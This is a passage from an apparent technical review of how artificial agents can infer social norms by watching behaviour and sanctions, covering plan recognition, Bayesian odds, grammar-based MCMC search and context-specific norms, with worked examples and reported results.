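The first driver takes Church Street and the second takes School Road:

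| Road | After the first trip | After the second trip |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | possibly prohibited | possibly prohibited |
| School Road | possibly prohibited | allowed |
| Church Street | allowed, possibly obligatory | allowed |
| Bridge | allowed, possibly obligatory | allowed, possibly obligatory |

After two trips, the newcomer suspects a prohibition on Mill Lane without having seen a sanction or asked anyone. This method can find a norm that everyone obeys, which the Otago algorithms could not do.

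The newcomer also suspects an obligation to cross the bridge. Every route from the station to the harbour that avoids Mill Lane crosses the bridge, so on this journey the obligation is equivalent to a prohibition on Mill Lane, and observing more such trips will never distinguish the two. A newcomer that obeys both norms will not get into trouble here, but it could go wrong on a journey where one can avoid Mill Lane without crossing the bridge.

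The algorithm can also list a step as a possible obligation when agents take it only because they have no other choice. If the bridge were the only way to the harbour, every driver would cross it, and the algorithm would list crossing it as a possible obligation. Oren and Meneguzzi recognise this problem but leave a filter for such cases to future work.

### When some drivers break the norm

The basic algorithm would permanently mark Mill Lane as allowed after a single driver used it. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore proposed a version that counts evidence for and against each candidate norm and keeps the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

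Suppose the newcomer sees 20 trips, ten by Church Street, nine by School Road and one, in breach of the norm, by Mill Lane. For prohibitions, the counts are:

| Road | Unused plans that included it | Trips that used it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| School Road | 11 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Church Street | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Bridge | 2 | 19 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 5, only the prohibition on Mill Lane survives, despite the violation.

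The right threshold depends on how many routes there are. If ten equally good routes each carry a tenth of the traffic, drivers pass up each route nine times for every time they use it. Each route has a ratio of 9, the same as a forbidden road that one driver in ten takes. To choose a sensible threshold, the newcomer would have to know roughly how often people break norms and how they divide among the permitted options.

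The published pseudocode also contains an error. It never increases its counter for evidence against each obligation, so one trip along Mill Lane would make the road a candidate obligation as well as a candidate prohibition. The algorithm deletes contradictory pairs, so the newcomer would lose the correct norm after a single violation, which the counting was meant to prevent. Increasing the counter whenever a driver skips the step would fix this.

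### Tests on simulated roads

Oren and Meneguzzi had tried an earlier form of the method on a simulated road network. Norms barred drivers from certain places or manoeuvres, such as left turns, or required them to pass through particular places. When all drivers complied, the newcomer identified the norms, but after seeing only a few trips it also inferred many false obligations. Oren and Meneguzzi give no figures for these results. This form of the method also did not take into account the task during which a norm applied.

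A master's thesis that Oren supervised provides numbers. Lazzarin (2013), in *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, built a network of 16 places joined by about 30 one-way roads, five of which the program prohibited at random. Three drivers travelled between random destinations and never used a prohibited road. An observer that knew the map tried to identify the five roads. Each run lasted about 400 moves, and there were 40 runs for each setting. Lazzarin varied how often the observer saw where the drivers were:

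| Observer sees each driver | Prohibited roads correctly identified, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| after every move | nearly always all 5 |
| after every 2 moves | 3.7 on average |
| after every 3 moves | 1.4 on average |
| after every 4 moves | 0 or 1 in most runs |

With a full view, the observer wrongly suspected at most two permitted roads of being prohibited in any run, and usually none. When its view had gaps, it had to guess the missing moves. In one of Lazzarin's examples, a driver is at place 9 and two moves later at place 11. The driver went through place 10, but the observer may guess place 13, which would require using a prohibited road. It then marks that road as allowed and never reconsiders, so a single wrong guess can make it miss a norm. Over 400 moves, it has many chances to make this mistake.

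Lazzarin also tested a sanction-based method, based on the Otago algorithm for prohibitions, with drivers who ignored the prohibitions when planning half of their trips. The method made almost 11 mistakes per run and wrongly flagged many permitted roads as possibly prohibited. Lazzarin concluded that plan recognition was the better choice, but the comparison was uneven. The sanction-based observer knew that somebody had recently broken a norm but not who, whereas the Otago agent records the offender. The observer also had no neighbours to ask, which is how the Otago agent eliminates false candidates.

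Oren and Meneguzzi later criticised their own method in a two-page conference abstract written with the Otago researchers, *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015). They objected that the basic version handles violations badly and that the counting version needs "prohibitively large amounts of memory" because it keeps counts for every possible norm. The group combined plan recognition with observed sanctions and ranked the possible norms by probability.

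In a network with almost 2,000 possible norms, an agent that followed the ten most likely scored up to 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. When violations were rare, it complied at least 70% of the time in societies with many norms and up to 99% in societies with few. These results are for the combined method, so they do not show how much plan recognition contributed.

In the full 2016 paper, Cranefield and colleagues tested the older counting method on its own, and it failed. They used a random network of 35 places, showed the newcomer up to 20 trips and repeated each test 50 times. Precision was the share of the newcomer's own plans that complied with the real norms, and recall was the share of all compliant plans that it was willing to use. With a 1% chance of violations, precision was 60% and recall was 11% after one trip. After five trips both were zero, and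 the newcomer believed in about 28 norms and had ruled out every compliant plan.

Cranefield and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 probably contributed to this, because it allowed a place to count as prohibited even if drivers had visited it almost twice as often as they had passed it up. Lazzarin's observer looked only for prohibitions and compared each trip with a single alternative, the shortest route on a map without prohibitions, so it started with far fewer candidates.

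Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their test norms in their own notation, which may have put the older methods at a disadvantage. They consider the comparison valid because they scored behaviour rather than the wording of norms. Scoring behaviour removes only part of any disadvantage, since a newcomer that cannot represent a norm will have trouble following it.

### Forbidden, slow or unknown

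Drivers might avoid Mill Lane because it is full of potholes. In discussing this case, Oren and Meneguzzi assume that everyone, including a newcomer, knows about the potholes, whereas a newcomer might not know that the police strictly enforce the speed limit on a certain road. But their algorithm compares each trip with every possible plan, however unpleasant, and never uses the newcomer's knowledge of the potholes, so it would list Mill Lane as prohibited.

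They admit that their method infers false norms when some plans take more effort than others, and they planned to account for this. Lazzarin partly avoided the problem by comparing trips only with the shortest route, so that avoiding a long detour didn't count as evidence of a norm. Even so, Lazzarin's observer wrongly suspected that some permitted roads were prohibited, nearly always the same few that drivers found inconvenient. Real roads would probably cause more of these errors, because every road in the simulation took equally long to drive. Cranefield and colleagues suggest giving more weight to plans that take less effort, but they weighted all plans equally in their own tests.

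Weighting plans requires knowing what drivers care about. Machine learning researchers who infer safety rules from expert behaviour face the same problem. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) points out that if breaking a rule only adds a cost, an observer cannot tell whether somebody chose a path to avoid that cost or because the path was better anyway. Its method therefore assumes that the experts' other costs are known. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) makes a similar assumption, because many combinations of goals and rules can produce the same behaviour. The main method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) does too. It generates behaviour that would have earned the expert more reward and treats it as probably forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi's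 method uses alternative plans much as this one uses generated behaviour, but it does not check whether the driver would have preferred them.

Even when an observer knows people's goals, it can infer too many prohibitions. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note that such methods tend to treat everything the expert did not do as forbidden. They reduce the problem by learning from experts who perform several tasks under the same rules. A kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, and each task shows that some further actions are allowed. Similarly, the newcomer would watch drivers with many destinations.

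Watching people who want different things also helps. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses the example of drivers who have different routes and preferences but share the rules of the road. It does not assume that the observer knows those preferences. Its learner treats only combinations of observed safe behaviour as safe. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner may do very badly on a new task. In the Mill Lane example, the learner would stay off the road whether or not a norm prohibited using it.

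When different kinds of road users avoid the same road, personal taste is easier to rule out than a drawback they all share. If cyclists, taxi drivers and delivery drivers all avoid Mill Lane, they are unlikely to share a private dislike of it, but they may all hate potholes. Tractor drivers have little reason to mind potholes, so if they avoid the road too, the newcomer has better evidence of a norm. The method does not single out such cases, because it pools all trips regardless of who made them.

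People seem to weigh norms and desires together. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 Americans short illustrated stories, including one in which someone drops paper in the street. Participants thought a norm against littering was less likely after seeing the person litter, and more likely again if a bystander asked the litterer to pick the paper up. For this story, models that included both norms and desires matched participants' answers better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.93) than a model with only desires (0.77) or only norms (0.46). When everyone complies, the newcomer lacks evidence like the bystander's request.

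Drivers may also avoid Mill Lane because they have never heard of it. The method rules this out by assuming that everyone has the same library of plans and that the newcomer knows it. Cranefield and colleagues argue that the newcomer can often work out the possible plans from public information, such as bus routes and timetables, and that it needs only the plans behind visible behaviour. Failing that, it can assume that others are like itself. They defend this assumption as a way to get started, which is reasonable, but a newcomer is especially likely to be wrong about it. For example, a newcomer with a new map may know of a shortcut that the locals do not.

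Drivers may also avoid Mill Lane because other drivers always jam it, even if no norm forbids using it. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that agents do not interfere with one another and do not address this case.

### Taking old evidence to a new town

The method's norms apply to tasks, so it cannot record which society a trip belongs to. This matters when a norm concerns a manoeuvre that drivers can perform anywhere, such as turning left. Suppose an agent learns to drive in a town that allows left turns and then moves to one that prohibits them. Under the basic algorithm, the agent would have permanently marked left turns as allowed when it first saw one in the old town, so it would never suspect the new town's norm, however long it watched.

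The counting version could recover, but slowly. If the agent had seen 100 left turns in the old town and used a threshold of 5, the new town's drivers would have to pass up more than 500 plans with a left turn before the agent suspected a prohibition. The agent could avoid the delay by keeping separate counts for each town, if it knew where the border was.

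## Weighing the evidence for a norm by probability (2016–2021)

When a driver doesn't take a road, this is weaker evidence of a norm against using it if there were many other good routes. The counting version of plan recognition doesn't account for the number of alternatives or for sanctions. The Otago algorithm for prohibitions uses only cases where a sanction occurs.

In 2016 Cranefield and colleagues, a group that included the inventors of both methods, set out to use both kinds of evidence. They argued that the older methods suited only societies where agents nearly always break the norms or nearly always keep them. If a third of drivers use a prohibited road, for example, the offenders will cause errors in the basic plan recogniser, and the Otago algorithm will learn nothing from the drivers who avoid the road.

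Their alternative was Bayesian inference, a way of revising a belief as evidence comes in. The newcomer calculates how probable each new observation would be if a certain norm existed and how probable it would be if there were no norms, then shifts its belief towards the explanation that makes the observation more probable.

### Comparing a norm with no norm

The newcomer compares each candidate norm, H, with the hypothesis that there are no norms, H₀:

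O(H : H₀ | D) = O(H : H₀) × p(D | H) / p(D | H₀)

- D is the new observation: the path a driver took and any sanctions along it.
- O(H : H₀) is the prior odds, or how many times likelier the newcomer considered H than H₀ before the observation.
- p(D | H) is the probability of the observation if H is in force.
- p(D | H₀) is the probability of the same observation if there are no norms.
- O(H : H₀ | D) is the posterior odds, which become the prior odds for the next observation.

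The formula uses odds because probabilities would require a complete list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Norms do not meet this requirement, since several can be in force at once and two can be equivalent. For example, if a driver can get from a to d only through b or c, forbidding the driver to go to b after a has the same effect as requiring the driver to go to c. With odds, the newcomer can assess each norm against H₀ without considering the others.

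Suppose four equally good routes connect two towns and the newcomer suspects that a norm prohibits the hill road. Without a norm, a driver takes each route with probability 1/4. If the norm exists and everyone obeys it, a driver takes each of the other three with probability 1/3. Each driver who avoids the hill road multiplies the odds that the norm exists by (1/3) / (1/4), or 4/3, and eight such drivers multiply them by about 10. With fifty routes instead of four, it would take about 114 drivers to have the same effect.

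Suppose a driver takes the hill road and a bystander yells. If the yell is 30 times more likely when the norm exists than when it doesn't, it multiplies the odds of the norm by 30, about as much as 12 avoidances would. But the driver's choice of the hill road is evidence against the norm. If the newcomer assumed that everyone obeys norms, this one trip would reduce the odds to zero. The newcomer therefore needs a model of how often agents break norms.

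### Modelling violations and sanctions

In the model of Cranefield and colleagues, an agent first decides whether to let norms constrain it. If so, it chooses at random among the plans that reach its goal without breaking a norm. If not, it chooses at random among all the plans that reach its goal, so it may still comply by chance. In the example, if drivers heed the norm on a share c of trips, they take each of the three permitted routes with probability c/3 + (1 − c)/4 and the hill road with probability (1 − c)/4.

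In the experiments, each violation had a 99% chance of being noticed and, if noticed, a 99% chance of being punished. There was also a 1% chance at each step that somebody would punish a driver for reasons unrelated to any norm. A sanction therefore followed a violation about 98% of the time and any other step 1% of the time. A sanction right after a suspected violation is about 98 times more likely if the norm exists than if it doesn't. If no sanction follows, the odds that the norm exists fall by a factor of about 50.

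The newcomer multiplies the odds by both ratios, one for the route and one for the sanctions. With these settings, each trip in the four-route example would change the odds of the norm as follows, depending on how often drivers ignore norms:

| What the newcomer sees | Ignored on 1% of trips | Ignored on 30% | Always ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another route, no sanction | × 1.33 | × 1.23 | × 1 |
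| Hill road, sanction | × 0.98 | × 29 | × 98 |
| Hill road, no sanction | ÷ 5,000 | ÷ 170 | ÷ 50 |

When drivers often ignore norms, the newcomer learns little from their routes and mainly from sanctions. When they almost always comply, a punished violation hardly changes the odds, even though a yell at a driver on the hill road looks like good evidence. This is because the newcomer considers it about as unlikely that someone would break the norm as that someone would yell for no reason, so the two nearly cancel out.

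The newcomer also has to know the rates for the society it is watching, because a wrong rate can reverse its conclusion. In the Otago parks, punishers who objected to littering reacted to a quarter of the cases they saw. Suppose a newcomer sees four people litter and one of them get punished. If it assumes that punishment follows 98% of violations, the three unpunished cases outweigh the punished one, and the evidence divides the odds of the norm by about 1,300. If it correctly assumes about 25%, the same evidence multiplies the odds by about 11. A newcomer has no obvious way to know this rate before it knows the norms.

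Bullies are another difficulty, because the model treats unjustified punishments as random. Two yells at people in hats would multiply the odds of a norm against hats by almost 10,000, even if both came from the same bully. Cranefield and colleagues proposed using reputations to give less weight to agents that often punish trustworthy ones, but left this to later work.

### Tests on a road network

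The tests used the network of 35 places on which the older plan-recognition method had failed. There were 1,932 candidate norms, seven of them real. Each candidate required or forbade a driver to do one of three things: visit a place, go there directly after a certain other place, or go there at some later point after it. The newcomer followed the candidates with the highest odds, usually 18 of them, even if some were less likely than there being no norm. When it followed 18, at least 11 were not among the real ones.

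The averages over 50 repetitions, with precision and recall again scored on the newcomer's plans, were:

| Drivers ignore norms on | Precision / recall after 1 trip | After 5 trips | After 20 trips | Otago methods after 20 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of trips | 63% / 43% | 60% / 86% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% |
| 30% of trips | 40% / 31% | 53% / 78% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% |
| 60% of trips | 58% / 35% | 55% / 82% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% |
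| all trips | 35% / 23% | 62% / 51% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian method reached high recall after only five to ten trips, except where drivers always ignored the norms, and it did far better than the older methods at every violation rate. But the results do not fit the group's explanation of those methods' failures. Under that explanation, the Otago algorithms should have done best where violations were common, but they did worst there. Plan recognition should have worked at a violation rate of 1%, but it also failed. Both older methods inferred too many restrictions in every kind of society, so the experiment does not show that they had particular trouble with a mixture of compliance and violation.

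The newcomer's precision is less impressive than its recall. After 20 trips, a third or more of its plans would still break a norm, and at the lowest violation rate precision had barely changed since the first trip. The newcomer mostly learned which plans it had been wrong to rule out. A newcomer that ignored norms would rule out nothing and have perfect recall, but the paper does not report what its precision would be, so it is hard to tell how much of the 65% precision came from learning.

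The shape of the network may have limited what the newcomer could learn. Stephen Cranefield and Ashish Dhiman later noted that the network was a tree, with only one route between any two places unless a driver doubles back. If the drivers' plans did not include doubling back, they had no alternative routes to avoid, so their routes could count as evidence against a norm but never for one.

Seeing sanctions helped most when violations were common. In a longer run of 100 trips, with norms ignored on 30% of them, a newcomer that could see sanctions had higher precision but lower recall than one that could not. Cranefield and colleagues suspect that punishments unrelated to any norm led the newcomer that saw them to rule out some permitted plans.

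### Norms between governments

*Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield, 2020) applied the odds formula to real events. GDELT is a database that software compiles from news reports, with codes for events such as consulting, threatening or providing aid. The researchers arranged a year of events between governments, from June 2018 to June 2019, into 513,906 sequences, each involving two countries.

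Nobody has a list of the plans that governments follow, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each event from the ones before it, and used this model to represent the hypothesis that there were no norms. They also estimated, rather than assumed, how often governments complied with each candidate norm and how often sanctions followed violations.

They found 173 norms that were more likely than no norm, nearly all of them obligations triggered by an earlier event. The norm with the highest odds was an unconditional obligation to consult the other country. Governments met it in 22.5% of sequences, and sanctions followed about 1% of the violations. The norm with the second-highest odds was an obligation to consult a country that has consulted you, which governments met about half the time.

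These look more like habits than norms. Governments already dealing with each other tend to consult, and a model that includes this tendency will predict events better whether or not anyone feels obliged to consult. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that the database cannot show whether governments are aware of the norms, but they are somewhat encouraged that every norm they found had sanctions. A sanction rate of 1% is weak support, though, because the 2016 experiments assumed a 1% chance of punishment at every step even without a norm.

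### Generating norms from a grammar

The 2016 method needs a complete list of candidate norms before it starts. It therefore cannot handle norms whose conditions can be any length, such as "after doing A, then B, then C, do D", because there are infinitely many of them. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replaced the list with a grammar that can generate any norm in a language and a search that examines only some of those norms.

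Their grammar is a set of rules for building an expression piece by piece. Where a rule offers several options, each has a probability. The norms concern a robot arm that picks up coloured blocks and puts each one down in one of three zones. One norm in the language comes about like this:

1. The opening rule offers no norm, a single obligation or prohibition, or one of these with a permission. It selects an obligation with a permission.
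2. The obligation needs a condition and a zone. The rules fill in the condition "the robot has just put a red block of any shape in zone 1, and the next block has any colour and any shape", and the zone 2.
3. The permission needs an action, a colour, a shape and a zone. The rules fill in putting down, any colour, square and zone 3.

As a result, after putting a red block in zone 1, the robot must put the next block in zone 2, though a square block may also go in zone 3. A condition can contain another condition, so a norm in the language can be arbitrarily long.

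The probabilities in the grammar also supply the prior beliefs. The prior probability that there is no norm is one half, and shorter, more general norms have higher priors than longer, more specific ones. If a permission makes no difference to what the robot may do, the version without it explains the observations equally well and has the higher prior, so the newcomer prefers that version.

To search the language, Cranefield and Dhiman adapted a method for finding programs that explain data, presented in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019). It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, a random walk that tends to spend more time at better explanations. The walk starts from a norm generated at random from the grammar. At each step, the program picks a random part of the current norm, such as its condition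 or one colour, and uses the grammar to generate a replacement. It then scores the old and new norms by how well each explains the observations and how probable each is under the grammar. It always moves to a new norm that scores higher, and sometimes to one that scores lower, so that it does not get stuck. In a long enough walk, the share of steps spent at each norm approaches that norm's probability given the observations.

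Cranefield and Dhiman penalized norms that explain the observations no better than having no norm. Without this penalty, much of the walk could be over norms about blocks the robot never handles.

### The block-moving robot

In the simulated task, the robot had to clear five blocks from part of a table, in any order. The hidden norm was the one about red blocks in zone 1. The newcomer saw no sanctions, so it could infer the norm only from where the robot put the blocks.

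Without a norm, a block goes to each zone with probability 1/3. If the robot has just put a red block in zone 1 and is following the norm, a block that is not square is certain to go to zone 2, so each such move is three times as likely under the norm as without it. A square block may go to zone 2 or zone 3, so either move is only 1.5 times as likely. The newcomer can therefore detect the permission from behaviour, as an exception to the obligation, even though nobody comments on permitted acts.

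Cranefield and Dhiman varied how often the robot ignored the norm, from never to 55% of the time. They ran three trials at each of 12 rates, with ten random walks of 4,800 steps per trial. Up to a rate of about 25%, the norm with the highest probability was the real one or an equivalent. Above that, the hypothesis of no norm sometimes scored higher, and in some trials the walks never found the real norm. Selecting the norm that the walks visited most often gave these results:

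| Robot ignores the norm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| never | 92% | 97% |
| 10% of the time | 98% | 98% |
| 25% | 84% | 94% |
| 35% | 77% | 88% |
| 55% | 82% | 94% |

These scores are high partly because the norm seldom applies. If only one of the five blocks were red and none were square, a robot that placed blocks at random would comply about 82% of the time. A precision of 98% would then be a real improvement over the 82% expected from ignoring the norm. The more convincing result is that the search could find one particular norm in an infinite language when the robot usually followed it.

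The search had not settled, however. A statistic that should fall towards 1 as separate walks come to agree rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The newcomer can still use the walks to find a good norm, but should not treat the share of steps they spend at each norm as that norm's probability. On the older road network, the new method did about as well as the 2016 one at the lowest violation rate and slightly worse at 30%. Its advantage is that it can handle languages with too many possible norms to list.

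### What the newcomer already knows

In both experiments, the newcomer knows the agents' goals. On the roads it knows each driver's start, destination and possible routes, and at the table it knows which blocks the robot has to move. This assumption is difficult to relax, because a desire can explain behaviour as well as a norm can. Tan and Ong modelled how people infer norms and desires together, assuming that members of a group share norms but have their own desires. In one of their stories, a customer leaves a tray on a restaurant table instead of returning it. The judgements of a model with desires alone had a correlation of 0.944 with participants' judgements, close to the 0.944 to 0.981 of the models that also included norms. So even with a sensible model, it may be hard to show that norms were needed to explain what somebody did.

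The newcomer's language must also be able to express the real norm, since Bayesian inference can only rank the hypotheses available to it. The road language cannot express a prohibition that applies only to lorries or only at night. The block language allows at most one obligation or prohibition, so it could not fully describe a workshop with two unrelated prohibitions. The 2016 method is similarly limited because it scores norms one at a time and leaves the scoring of whole sets to later work.

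Both papers also assume that the observed agents already know the norms and that every observation comes from one society. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) kept the first assumption for whole populations of learners.

### Society A or society B?

The odds formula works for any two hypotheses, so it could also help an agent decide which of two familiar societies it is in. The agent would replace H with "society A's norms are in force" and H₀ with "society B's norms are in force".

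Suppose society A prohibits the hill road, society B prohibits the coast road, and drivers in both ignore norms on 1% of trips. The agent remembers both sets of norms but does not know which society it is in. Seeing a driver on either of the other two routes gives it no information, because both societies allow them. Seeing a driver on the coast road multiplies the odds of being in society A by 133. One informative trip could therefore be enough to identify the society, whereas learning the prohibition from scratch took eight trips to reach odds of 10 to 1. If drivers ignored norms on 30% of trips, the same observation would multiply the odds by only about 4, and the agent would need several such observations.

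The agent should also allow for a third society that it has never visited. Otherwise it would have to choose between A and B even if what it saw fit neither.

Neither Cranefield and colleagues nor Cranefield and Dhiman make this comparison. Their newcomers have no memories of other societies to compare and do not record where an observation took place. Murali and colleagues likewise look only for norms that bind all countries, and suggest searching for the norms of particular groups of countries in future work.

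Without such a comparison, evidence from an old society can mislead the agent for a long time. Suppose an agent watches 100 trips in a town that allows the hill road, 25 of which take it without a sanction, and then moves to a town that prohibits the road. With the settings from the 2016 experiments and a violation rate of 1%, it would have to see about 670 drivers avoid the hill road before the odds of a prohibition returned to their starting point. An agent moving the other way, after seeing 100 drivers avoid the road, would need to see only four use it without a sanction to overturn its belief in a prohibition.

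The same arithmetic can also help determine whether a norm binds one group or everyone. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people reason this way. They showed 480 adults an island with two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. Both groups wore ribbons at the same rate, but all four examples of rule-breaking that participants saw came from one group.

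If the rule binds everyone, it would be a coincidence for all four examples to come from the same small group. When that group makes up 20% of the islanders, each example is five times likelier if the rule binds only that group, so four examples multiply the odds by 5⁴, or 625. When the group makes up 80%, they multiply the odds by only about 2.4. Participants' judgements moved in the direction the formula predicts, but not nearly as far:

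| Size of the group with the violations | Model: rule also binds the other group | Participants who said so |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of islanders | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The model started with no preference between the two hypotheses, while people seem to expect rules to apply widely. That expectation may be reasonable for ribbons on a small island, but it would lead a traveller to follow norms in countries where they do not apply. Participants could also see which group each islander belonged to, an advantage that an agent on an unfamiliar road would lack.

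## Tying norms to contexts and kinds of actor (2014–2019)

When a phone rings in a library, its owner may whisper "hold on", go outside and take the call in a normal voice. Phone calls are prohibited in the library but allowed on the street, although both places belong to the same society. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), a group of computer scientists and psychologists, use this example in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*. They wanted robots to work out which norms hold in a particular context, such as a library, a jogging path or a boardroom. Most earlier methods looked for the norms of a whole society, or at best of one task, such as driving to the harbour.

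A norm in their system consists of a context, a type (obligation, prohibition or permission), an act and a range of belief. For example, a robot might believe to a degree between 0.3 and 0.6 that talking is prohibited in the library.

### A range instead of a probability

The range comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework that engineers use to combine readings from several sensors. The agent divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers to a question and may leave some undecided. The lower end of the range, called belief, is the weight on "yes". The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the weight on "no".

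Suppose the question is whether a library permits talking:

| Evidence | Yes | No | Undecided | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| A little, evenly divided | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Plenty, evenly divided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| A fair amount, mostly favourable | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

An agent that kept a single probability might store 0.5 in each of the first three cases. It could not tell a library it knows nothing about, where it should find out more, from one whose visitors disagree. Bayesian methods can also record this difference by keeping a distribution over the share of visitors who would permit talking, but they need a prior belief to start from. The group chose Dempster–Shafer theory partly because it does not need one.

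The agent starts with a range of 0 to 1 and moves both ends after each answer, towards 1 for a "yes" and towards 0 for a "no". If each new answer has a weight of 0.1, a first "yes" changes the range to 0.1 to 1, and a "no" after that changes it to 0.09 to 0.9. Either answer narrows the range by a tenth, so it is about 0.35 wide after ten answers and about 0.04 after thirty.

The width therefore measures how much evidence the agent has, and disagreement affects only where the range lies. Sarathy and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to imperfect agreement among the people the agent learned from, but their results do not support this. In one test, the agent's ranges for reading and talking in a library were both 0.37 wide, although everyone considered reading there permissible and only 42% considered talking permissible.

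### What people say is allowed

The answers came from two experiments with people recruited online. In the first, 100 participants each looked at four pictures of everyday scenes, such as a beach, a restaurant or a public bathroom. They had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there, and each participant answered only one of these three questions.

Of the people asked about permissions in the library, 84% mentioned reading and 68% mentioned studying. The top seven permitted acts for each of the eight scenes gave 56 in total, of which only five appeared in more than one scene.

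In the second experiment, 360 participants saw the same pictures and judged 14 acts for each. Seven were acts that people had often listed for that scene, and seven came from the lists for other scenes. Participants who were asked about permissions accepted 97% of the scene's own acts and 66% of those from other scenes. For the library, they accepted 43% of the acts from other scenes, and for the jogging path, 75%.

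The second experiment shows that the lists make permissions look more specific to each scene than they are. Nobody thinks of hand-washing as something a library permits, but that does not make it forbidden there. People still rejected about a third of the acts imported from other scenes, where all of them had been common answers, so an agent that carried its permissions from one scene to the next would often be wrong.

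Sarathy and colleagues then gave the algorithm 30 people's yes-or-no judgements about six acts in the library and six on the jogging path. Four of the acts, including running, appeared in both contexts. The algorithm kept the two contexts separate, and its estimates moved towards the share of people who had said yes in each.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the algorithm only had to keep a running average for each pair of act and context, and both were already labelled in the data. The people had also answered a direct question about what was allowed, whereas a robot in a real library would mostly see what visitors do. The group proposes treating conduct as an endorsement, so that a visitor who sits quietly endorses being quiet. But then two visitors who talk loudly endorse talking, even if everybody glares at them. A visitor who says nothing does not endorse a ban on talking,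 since people are often silent where they are free to talk. Unless the agent also counted the glares as evidence, conduct could only raise its belief that talking is permitted.

### An agent that does not know which room it is in

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, also from 2017, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle tested what happens when an agent is unsure of its context. Two simulated agents went from a library into a boardroom and received people's judgements about both rooms along the way. One agent always knew where it was, while the other was unsure near the threshold and counted what it learned there towards both rooms, to different degrees.

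| Act and context | People who called it permissible | Range, agent sure of its context | Range, agent unsure at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking, library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Drinking, library | no data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

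The unsure agent concluded that talking in the library was probably fine, because some of its evidence came from the boardroom. It also formed a view about drinking in the library, although it had no data on that. Across the ten combinations with data, the first agent's range always included the real share of people. The second agent's range included it in only four, though it missed by 0.03 or less in three of the others.

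The more worrying result is that the unsure agent's ranges were usually narrower, at about 0.22 compared with 0.37. Sarathy and colleagues had expected an agent that was less certain of its context to be less certain of the norms too, but they had also expected the extra data from the threshold to narrow its ranges. The second effect was larger. An agent that used the width to decide whether to ask someone would have asked less in the case where it was more often wrong. Splitting each observation between the rooms, with the two shares adding up to one, should remove most of this false confidence, but not the error itself.

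The researchers also set the second agent's uncertainty by hand at each point of the walk. The experiment therefore shows how uncertainty about the context affects learning, but not how an agent would work out how uncertain to be. The Otago agents had an even easier task, since they always knew when they had crossed a border.

An agent that is unsure which of two contexts it is in also differs from an agent that is in both. A boardroom inside a library, for example, may be subject to the library's norms as well as its own. In the experiment, an agent is always in one room or the other. If it mixed the evidence, it would put the permissibility of talking somewhere between 42% and 100%, which may be wrong for either room and for the two together.

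### Why obligations depend more on the scene

Later experiments suggest that a mistake about context does more damage to some kinds of norm than to others. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, analysed lists from 119 people and compared obligations with prohibitions. They also looked at response times in the experiment where people judged acts one by one:

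| | Obligations | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of norms listed per scene | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Top-ten norms unique to one scene | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| "Yes" to norms listed for the scene shown | 95% | 83% |
| "Yes" to norms listed for other scenes | 51% | 68% |
| Time to say "yes" to the scene's own norms | 1.09 s | 1.52 s |
| Time to say "yes" to other scenes' norms | 1.33 s | 1.37 s |

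The proposed explanation is that seeing a place immediately brings to mind what one should do there, whereas people recall a prohibition only when they consider doing what it forbids. Some beaches allow nudity, so others need an explicit rule against it. Murder is forbidden on every beach, and nobody who sees a picture of a beach lists a norm against it.

If this is right, a newcomer that learns a prohibition in one place has some reason to expect it in the next, but should be slower to assume that an obligation carries over. I would treat this inference cautiously, because participants were also worse at telling a scene's own prohibitions from imported ones, and the eight scenes differed greatly. Malle and colleagues point out that norms would probably have seemed less specific to their context if the scenes had been eight kinds of restaurant.

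### What a norm-competent machine would need

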